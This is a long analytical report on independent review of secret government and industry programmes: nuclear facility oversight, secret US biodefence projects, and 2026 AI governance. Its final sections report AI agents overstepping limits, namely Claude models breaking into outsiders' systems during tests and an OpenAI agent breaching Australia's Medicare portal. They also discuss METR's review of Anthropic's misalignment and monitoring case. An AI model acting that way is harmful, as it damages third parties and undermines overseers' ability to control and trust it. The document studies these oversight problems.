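The Drell panel disbanded after its report. Congress had already created a permanent reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in 1988, but to review the factories and laboratories rather than the weapons themselves. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the weapons complex had put production ahead of safety for much of the Cold War. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators doubted that the Energy Department could supervise itself. In the presentation *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Sosson, an Energy Department official, also cites growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

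The law provides for a board of five civilians, all respected experts in nuclear safety. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In 2025 the board had a staff of about 110, mostly technical, who oversaw about 100 facilities at ten sites. Inspectors worked full-time at five of the sites, and the board published their weekly reports.

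The board cannot order safety improvements. It publishes formal recommendations, which the secretary of energy must answer in writing but may reject. After the Department of Energy rejected a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the board instead required annual reports on safety improvements there.

The board's functions exclude the safety of the weapons themselves, so it could not have reviewed the design of SRAM-A or the W88. But it oversees the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers take apart and reassemble live warheads. The law entitles it to any weapons information it needs for that work, and to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.

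In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited this access. ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018) reports that in 2012 the board had urged the department to decontaminate a building at Savannah River, where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to extreme doses of radiation. Under the order, officials could treat such advice as outside the board's job.

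The board was poorly placed to resist. According to GAO, reviewers that year found its members so divided that staff morale had collapsed and outsiders questioned whether it could do its work. Congress nevertheless changed the law to limit the secretary's power to refuse the board access, and confirmed that the board could read internal drafts but not publish them. In 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on how access would work.

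The dispute returned on 10 March 2026, when two senior officials, one of them Sosson, sent a memorandum telling the department's site managers not to give the board draft safety standards and to refer any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters. They argued that the board was only advisory and that the department was legally responsible for its own facilities. Both points are true. Officials may well also write more cautiously if they know outsiders will read their drafts, but Congress had already considered and rejected that reason for withholding them. The memorandum also cited the clause that excludes weapon safety from the board's functions but omitted the next sentence, which gives the board access to weapons information. The DNFSB (2026) made these objections in a letter to the secretary in April, and it has much the better case on the text of the law.

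The board's staff had been reviewing electrical testers that workers connect to warheads at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear weapon, much the same hazard that Sandia had spent the 1970s trying to eliminate. On 11 March the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. The DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that it had been unable to complete the review. It reported eight explicit refusals of access in six months and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history". In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the dispute over the Nevada nuclear site was continuing.

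The board needs three members for a quorum but had only two from January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that one left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee. She was still the sole member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The Spokesman-Review had reported that without new members the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026, so it has presumably lost that power. Its staff still inspect sites and can demand reports from the department, but the department has ignored many of those demands.

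### When secret review works

All these reviewers had clearances, but officials could still keep files from them. In the mid-1970s Peurifoy learned that the armed services had stopped telling him about accidents involving weapons his laboratory had helped design. The Drell panel had a cooperative secretary of energy, but an unwilling secretary could probably have delayed it for months. The safety board's right of access is much stronger because it is written into law, but if the department refuses, the board's main remedy is to complain to the secretary and then to Congress.

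Reviewers also need technical staff of their own. Good judgement was enough for Percy Bridgman to see in 1946 that the case for an underwater test looked weak, but Spray's group had to burn circuit boards to discover that charred ones conduct electricity. The Drell panel had six months and no laboratory, so it had to rely on other people's calculations and leave the W88 unresolved. Permanent inspectors can return to a problem and notice when a promised repair has not happened.

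Someone outside the programme then has to hear the findings and have the power to act on them. For 15 years Sandia's engineers mostly addressed people who would have had to pay for the repairs or admit a mistake. Cheney took SRAM-A off alert about 14 months after Peurifoy briefed Glenn. Secrecy makes it harder to reach such people, but it has a legitimate purpose, because a published list of weaknesses could help a saboteur. The Drell panel put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section and published its general findings and recommendations, which gave the public enough to follow the argument.

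A reviewer can have all of this and still depend on the government it reviews to fill its seats. Congress made that problem worse after 2018, when it passed a defence act that strengthened the board's access but barred members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended. A president can now empty the board by not nominating anyone.

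## Secret biological defence research, 1997–2026

An inspector in a microbiology laboratory often can't tell whether the work is for attack or defence, because researchers may do the same experiments on the same germs for either purpose. Anyone reviewing secret biological research therefore has to judge its purpose as well as its safety.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on the same judgement. It bans types or quantities of germs that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. But the treaty does not define defensive research and provides no means of catching cheats, as Miller, Engelberg and Broad pointed out in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (2001).

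The surest way for a government to find out whether its vaccine would protect soldiers against an altered germ is to make the germ and test the vaccine. But someone might then steal the germ or let it escape, and the staff know how to make more. Publishing the work may show an attacker which defences fail, while keeping it secret leaves other governments with only an assurance that the purpose is defensive. The Soviet Union and Iraq both gave that assurance about programmes that were making weapons. A suspicious government may respond with secret "defensive" research of its own.

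*United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* argues that American projects of this kind make biological attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease. That is plausible but hard to measure, since the effect depends on how foreign officials interpret American motives. Troops who rely on a vaccine that doesn't work are also in danger, and a government can't find out whether a vaccine works without some research.

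### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed three secret American projects in The New York Times. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began the first, Clear Vision, in 1997. It feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale and had reports that at least one country was trying to buy it. After its spies failed to obtain one, the CIA built a replica and tested it at Battelle, a military contractor, using harmless substitutes for germs. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

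The CIA's lawyers concluded that the treaty allowed the project because its intent was defensive. The White House found out only after the work had started. Some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. But an assessment by several departments, led by a White House lawyer, also found no violation, and the project continued. When the tests ended in 2000, officials reopened the question and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty banned even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. The CIA maintained that it had the authority but ended the project before Clinton left office.

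The State Department official had a reasonable case. The treaty explicitly exempts germs kept for protective purposes, but its clause on weapons has no such exemption. The CIA could reply that the clause covers only equipment designed for hostile use, and that its replica was designed for study. But the original was a weapon, and the CIA had copied it to learn how well it would work.

The Pentagon ran the second project, Bacchus. Its experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials to show how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could do the same. They too used only harmless substitutes. Miller and colleagues mention no legal review of the factory while the work was under way, although a senior official in the Bush administration said in 2001 that all three projects were "fully consistent" with the treaty.

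The third project, Jefferson, belonged to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1997 Russian scientists published an account of an altered strain of anthrax that resisted their country's vaccine. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its troops with a different vaccine. Russia repeatedly promised a sample of the strain but never sent it. The CIA planned to recreate the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report of anyone trying to turn it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan, and Pentagon lawyers approved it as permitted by the treaty. When the article appeared, officials expected the National Security Council to give final approval within weeks. That day, a Pentagon spokeswoman described the work as a feasibility study, according to USINFO (2001).

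### Who knew

Clinton had developed an intense interest in germ weapons, but former officials said nobody had briefed him on these projects. They also said the Pentagon had never told the White House about the Nevada factory.

A CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the "appropriate Congressional oversight committees". White House officials said much the same of the research as a whole, according to Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research*. These accounts can be reconciled for Clear Vision, since the president's staff may know things that he does not, but they are harder to reconcile for Bacchus. Neither the spokesman nor the White House officials said how many members of Congress had heard about the projects or what those members had been told. Under the rules for special access programs, telling the committees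 can mean telling only a few senior members.

Lawyers did most of the reviewing, and they addressed the narrow question of whether the projects complied with the treaty. A project can comply and still be unsafe, or frighten other countries into doing something worse. A former senior official in Clinton's White House conceded that someone should have checked whether the projects were useful for defence as well as whether they were consistent with American arms-control pledges. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research, as reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such work could be justified only if other scientists and the public could examine it.

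An accident in these projects probably would not have been catastrophic, because two of them used no dangerous germs and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. The larger danger was that other governments would conclude that the United States had resumed making biological weapons and would resume making their own, perhaps with diseases that do spread between people. Lawyers can't estimate that risk by judging whether a project is legal.

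In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to inspectors. Battelle's laboratory in Ohio would probably have been one of those sites. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep projects like these secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Opponents argued that inspections would reveal American weaknesses to adversaries. That was a fair concern, but by rejecting the agreement the United States also gave up the chance to inspect other countries' laboratories.

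The disclosures drew little reaction abroad, as Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001). This is some evidence against the fear that exposure would wreck the treaty. But the attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, and most governments then had more urgent matters to raise with the United States.

### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union hid a far larger programme. After helping to write the treaty, it built what Miller and colleagues describe as entire cities for developing germ weapons, with tens of thousands of employees. American intelligence suspected the programme existed but did not understand its full extent until Soviet officials defected.

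On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind. More than 60 people died. The city's doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, and an autopsy identified anthrax about a week after the release. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes.

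In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government to explain the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A country that suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Inside the Soviet Union, no independent newspaper, court or legislature could demand the records. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors toured American cities presenting the official account, and some of the scientists who heard them found it plausible.

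The denial lasted until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the accident. Also in 1992, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. For its conclusion, the team drew on the pathologists' samples, which the official investigators had never wanted.

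Clear Vision and Jefferson were much smaller than the Soviet programme, which filled whole cities, but formal oversight did not reveal the facts in either country. In the United States, officials who disagreed with one another talked to reporters, and the government had to respond the same day. The Soviet officials who knew about the laboratory had no one similar to tell unless they defected.

### More money, and more secrets

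In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people in the worst biological attack in modern American history. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

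The government responded by spending much more on such laboratories. Annual budget requests for civilian biodefence rose from $414 million at the time of the attacks to about $7.6 billion for 2005, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*. The expansion included a new Homeland Security laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), to assess what attackers might do. CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) reports that officials originally intended to classify all its work. Battelle won the contract to run the laboratory.

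The Federation of American Scientists quotes a Dr Epstein, who told a House subcommittee that classified research at Homeland Security would be one of the most controversial parts of American biodefence. He wanted a heavy presumption of openness, because disease kills millions every year and restricting knowledge about it can lead to more deaths. But he accepted that some secrecy was necessary while hostile groups were looking for weapons.

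Secret planning has since also reached the civilian health agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. An NIH list of committees includes a working group that the National Security Council asked to draw up a classified research agenda for medical defences against unknown threats.

### An advisory board with few members

The best-known outside body in this field is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the government set it up because research on vaccines or how diseases work can also help someone make a weapon, and some officials worried about what scientists were publishing.

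The board can only advise. Its charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members, but the published list has five. The charter, filed in April 2024, assigns the board a fifth of one employee's time and expires after two years unless the government renews it. The last meeting listed was in November 2024.

The charter does not mention classified research. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office all have non-voting members who can listen to the board's discussions, but the charter gives the board no right to hear about those agencies' secret projects.

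In late 2024, Undark found that two committees in the health department decided whether individual proposed experiments were likely to make germs more dangerous and whether the work should go ahead. The department would not name the members or say how many there were. A former federal official called the secrecy around one of the panels "totally crazy". The committees mostly dealt with unclassified grants, so a lack of public information about a review does not always mean that the research is secret.

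### The rules of 2024 and 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided risky experiments into two categories. For the first, a committee at the laboratory assessed the risks and benefits, and the agency funding the work decided whether to approve it. The second covered experiments on germs that might cause a pandemic. A panel in the agency's parent department also had to review these, and its members could not report directly to the head of the office that wanted to fund the work. A senior official then made the decision.

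This system was more careful than anything the 2001 projects went through, but each department still reviewed its own research. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump signed an order calling for its revision or replacement within 120 days, according to Oklahoma State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern*. The order also led agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society.

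The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide body must first review any experiment that might fall into that class and make a recommendation. The body must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations, which is a clear improvement on anonymous committees. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set it up. The 2025 suspension continues until the body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance.

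The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but it will review the projects of the agencies that set it up, its members include officials, and the agency paying for the research still makes the final decision. According to GAO, two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board with the power to approve or refuse funding. Because both policies came from the White House rather than Congress, a president can replace the current one as easily as Trump replaced the first.

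The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions could stop research the country needs for responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry that the vague wording will make it harder to tell what is allowed.

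### Do the rules cover secret work?

Neither policy mentions classified research. Both apply to any federal agency that funds research with dangerous germs, including research in the government's own laboratories. Read literally, they cover a secret Pentagon project in the same way as a university grant. But neither policy says how a laboratory should submit a secret proposal, which reviewers need clearances, or what happens if an agency decides that the reviewers don't need to know about it. In its official summary, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, promises a "public-facing" review body, which suggests that open research was the main concern.

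The 2026 policy has a fast route for research that is "critical to national security". The head of an agency can ask for a review within 30 days, after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. This consultation is an improvement on Carter's 1977 directive, under which the science adviser might never hear of a secret experiment. However, the agency can use the fast route only if the potential benefits of the research exceed its potential risks, so the agency's head has to judge this, the main question in the review, before the reviewers see the proposal.

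Of the projects of 2001, Clear Vision and Bacchus would probably fall outside both policies, even if those policies cover secret work, because neither altered a dangerous germ. Creating the Jefferson anthrax strain is the kind of experiment the policies were written for. Under the 2024 rules it would probably have belonged in the first category, since anthrax is not a likely cause of a pandemic. A committee at Battelle would have assessed it, and the Defense Intelligence Agency would have approved its own project. Under the 2026 rules the new body would have to examine the proposal if someone submitted it, and might well conclude that the ban applied.

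Enforcement would also be weaker for secret work. The policy's main penalty is the loss of federal funding for up to five years, which could ruin a university laboratory but makes little sense for an agency that provides the funding. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declare that the rules don't apply, but it would need access to secret files to audit secret projects.

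Oversight of secret biological research still seems to depend mostly on the agency running it. The agency's lawyers check the project against the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Pentagon and Homeland Security have internal groups that do the same. The National Security Council and the relevant committees of Congress can ask questions about projects they know of. None of the published rules requires an independent biologist to estimate what could go wrong.

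In 2001, officials from both administrations complained that the government had no central system for vetting such proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* finds a similar gap today, because White House officials who notice a new biological danger have no single agency they can assign to deal with it.

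## Secret and military AI work in 2026

The biological projects of 2001 belonged to government agencies, so at least some officials always knew they existed. The companies that built the most capable AI systems of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided how their own staff could use them and held most of the information about what the systems could do. In earlier cases the government kept a danger secret, but with AI it can be among those who don't know about the danger.

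Companies restrict access to some of these systems. In the spring, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Models of its class could find software security flaws extraordinarily quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

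An AI model can be dangerous before its public release because the company's own staff use it first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. If this is right, a government review just before public release comes after the more dangerous period.

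According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies keep some safety information secret because it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. Governments have long given the first reason for classifying weapons data. The second has less to do with public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so an honest account of a danger could cost them money.

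### Who decides now

Company leaders decide whether to train a model, how to use it internally and when to release it. In 2026 the White House began to override some of their release decisions. An article in Westword recounts that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to let more organisations use Mythos. In June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a less powerful, locked-down version that the company had launched publicly three days earlier. Anthropic suspended access to both models.

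According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, Anthropic said the government apparently "believes it has become aware" of a way around Fable 5's restrictions. The wording suggests that officials had not fully explained the danger even to the company. The executive branch could evidently stop a model within days, but nobody outside it could judge whether it had a good reason.

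The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, shares the work with the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Much of the industry wanted to deal mainly with Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had technical experts and existing agreements with companies. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had given that role to the centre, which then had a different name. But after the centre announced agreements with three large AI companies in May 2026, the White House told it to delete the announcement, stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. Whatever the memorandum's formal status, the White House was not following that part of it, and a president can withdraw or ignore such a memorandum without asking Congress.

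By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being President Trump's new name for AI (Croxton, *'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). This may make it harder for the centre to deliver test results that the president's staff do not want.

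Some officials preferred to give the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models as an adversary would.

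The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so moving the tests there takes them from a civilian agency to a largely military one, although it reports to civilian officials. One of them is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October to lead a new AI task force. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice. The Pentagon may take on more of this work. In May the administration was considering requiring it to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

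All these officials answer to the president. When they disagree with a company about a model, the executive branch wants to stay ahead of China and the company wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Someone who thought that neither should run the risk would have no role in the decision.

### What Congress has a right to hear

A secret military AI system could be a special access program. Section 119 would then entitle the defence committees to advance notice of the program, but not to notice of any danger it posed. The intelligence agencies have a separate duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, which should cover the NSA's work on unreleased models.

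Both duties fall on officials. A company that builds a dangerous model with its own money is not running a government programme, so Congress may learn of the model only if the company or an agency chooses to disclose it. Legislators can demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. By July Congress had failed to pass any comprehensive AI safety law (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026), though members introduced bills that month to let federal authorities halt models and to require audits (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). In late September Speaker Mike Johnson appeared at the White House with Trump and several AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

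California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. State officials arguably have a better right to this information than Congress does.

When a company reports an incident to Congress, it also supplies the interpretation. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. The company wrote to Congress that an error in setting up the tests best explained the incidents, and that they did not show the models had "misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's list that says the company later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded that it could have handled the matter better. A committee with its own cleared technical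 staff, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had, could have looked at the logs before accepting either account.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Early in 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other contractors from using its products, and Anthropic sued. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei later listed the dispute among the safety decisions that had cost the company most commercially.

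This dispute was about using a technology rather than building or testing it, but the main question was still who may accept a risk. Anthropic argued partly that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a risk estimate its engineers were well placed to make. The department could fairly answer that an elected government should decide which risks to run in a war, and that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations.

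But a requirement that uses be "lawful" prohibits little when Congress has written few rules about AI. In practice, the limits on the military's use of Claude were the ones a private company had put in a contract. That protection is fragile, since the company can change its mind and the department can buy from someone else. An officer inside a secret programme who shared the company's doubts would have had nobody to sue. A supplier that loses a contract, however, has a reason to complain in public, and this gave the public a rare chance to see the argument.

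### The rules that only the companies could read

On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss how the government would review their most capable models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those attending, and reports no plan to make the details public. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

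The participating companies could see the rules, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that no one else could. Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had also reviewed a draft. So the companies under review helped shape rules that were kept from the people they were supposed to protect.

Outsiders could not establish when the tests would happen. Semafor reported that the government was asking for the most powerful models 30 days before release, while Coleman reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. These may be accounts of different drafts, but the difference matters because testers could find a serious problem in a month that they would probably miss in an afternoon.

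Coleman also reports that the framework excluded open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, possibly because the strongest American models are mostly proprietary. But the case for testing before release is stronger for an open-source model than for an equally dangerous proprietary one, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A company can withdraw a proprietary model if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did in June.

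Lawmakers complained before and after the meeting. In July Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Axios there was "far too much confusion" for both the country and the developers about the White House's vetting. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Patrick Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. In October Democrats were still pressing the White House to release the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

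Semafor's columnist gave the critics' best comparison, that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. He thought the more likely explanation for the secrecy was that officials had little to hide, because nobody had yet worked out how to test AI models well. If he was right, secrecy protected very little, and publishing the framework would have let outside experts help improve it. The argument for hiding the test questions is better, because a company could train its model to pass them. But that would not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long they have, or what happens to a model that fails.

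In late September, six companies signed the public Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation. Anyone can now complain if a signatory breaks its commitments, but a moral commitment gives no one the power to inspect a company or stop its work.

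### Three months before Australia heard

Governments outside the United States depend even more on what the companies choose to tell them. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

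A company may delay like this because it knows what its agent has done but is slow to report it, or because it does not know. A legal deadline for reporting could fix the first problem, but it is useless for the second until the company monitors its agents well enough to notice what they do. Fixing the second problem would require a rule that sets standards for the company's internal monitoring, and a foreign government has little hope of enforcing that against a developer in California.

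The breach was not a catastrophe, and people might have discovered a worse one sooner because they would have noticed the damage. But Australia had no part in testing the agent or deciding that it was safe to run, and it learned of the risk only after an accident.

### The NSA's request to stop

Encryption is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and state secrets unreadable to anyone without the key. Most of the world uses a few standard systems, so an easy way to break them would be a catastrophic risk. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two advances that researchers had made using a version of Mythos, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the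 most widely used cipher of its type.

The companies had also made progress that they did not publish. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

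The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The New York Times revealed the request on 3 December, relying on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This does not quite contradict the reports, since the agency might not regard a pause in one narrow field as slowing AI.

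OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards built to resist quantum computers. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They did not announce a pause. Clayton praised cooperation between the companies and the government in a statement the same day.

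This case went better than most of the earlier ones in several ways. The people who found the danger reported it while it was still only a possibility, to a government agency that could understand it. The NSA responded by warning the public in early December and publishing guidance on moving to safer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. Limiting the number of people working on the research was a reasonable precaution, because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it and, as VandeHei points out, the companies are responsible for their own security.

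The NSA has its own interest in the decision, though, because part of its job is to read other countries' communications. A weakness that only it and a few companies understood could be very valuable to it. That gives it a reason to want the work continued under its own supervision, and perhaps to want some details kept secret for longer than public safety requires. There is no evidence that this happened, but the request was informal and became public only because someone told a newspaper. Academic cryptographers, the outside experts best able to judge whether a pause was necessary, could not assess findings they had not seen.

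### China

Fear of China is behind much of the American secrecy, but China's own arrangements are harder to see. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an unreleased model or a military one. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping, who also leads the Communist Party. A politician therefore controls the military, but no independent legislature or court could require it to explain what an AI project might do. Chinese officials may well review such risks carefully in private, but outsiders have no way to check.

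### What METR was able to check

The best evidence on whether outsiders can review a secret AI system comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It has no legal powers and sees only what companies agree to show it. In 2026 it reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In an early review, METR (2026) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and development, which could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. In May it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about what the model could do, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably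 have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

The October review dealt with misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report, which contained material withheld from the public. Anthropic's case covered Mythos 5 and a system it called "Model 2". It made eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment.

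METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on its view that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the withheld material, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

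The models' limited ability protects people only until a more capable one arrives, and the developers were releasing new models every few months. The finding about monitoring is also good evidence that access is valuable, because the public report gave too favourable a picture.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had only a document to work from, so they could test whether the argument was coherent but could not run the monitoring systems or question the engineers. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

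On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team better access to its information, similar to what employees have. According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but could still insist on removing information in certain narrow categories. METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.

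The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside opinion is especially useful here because Anthropic both sets that threshold, which it had just revised in the August report, and decides whether its models have crossed it.

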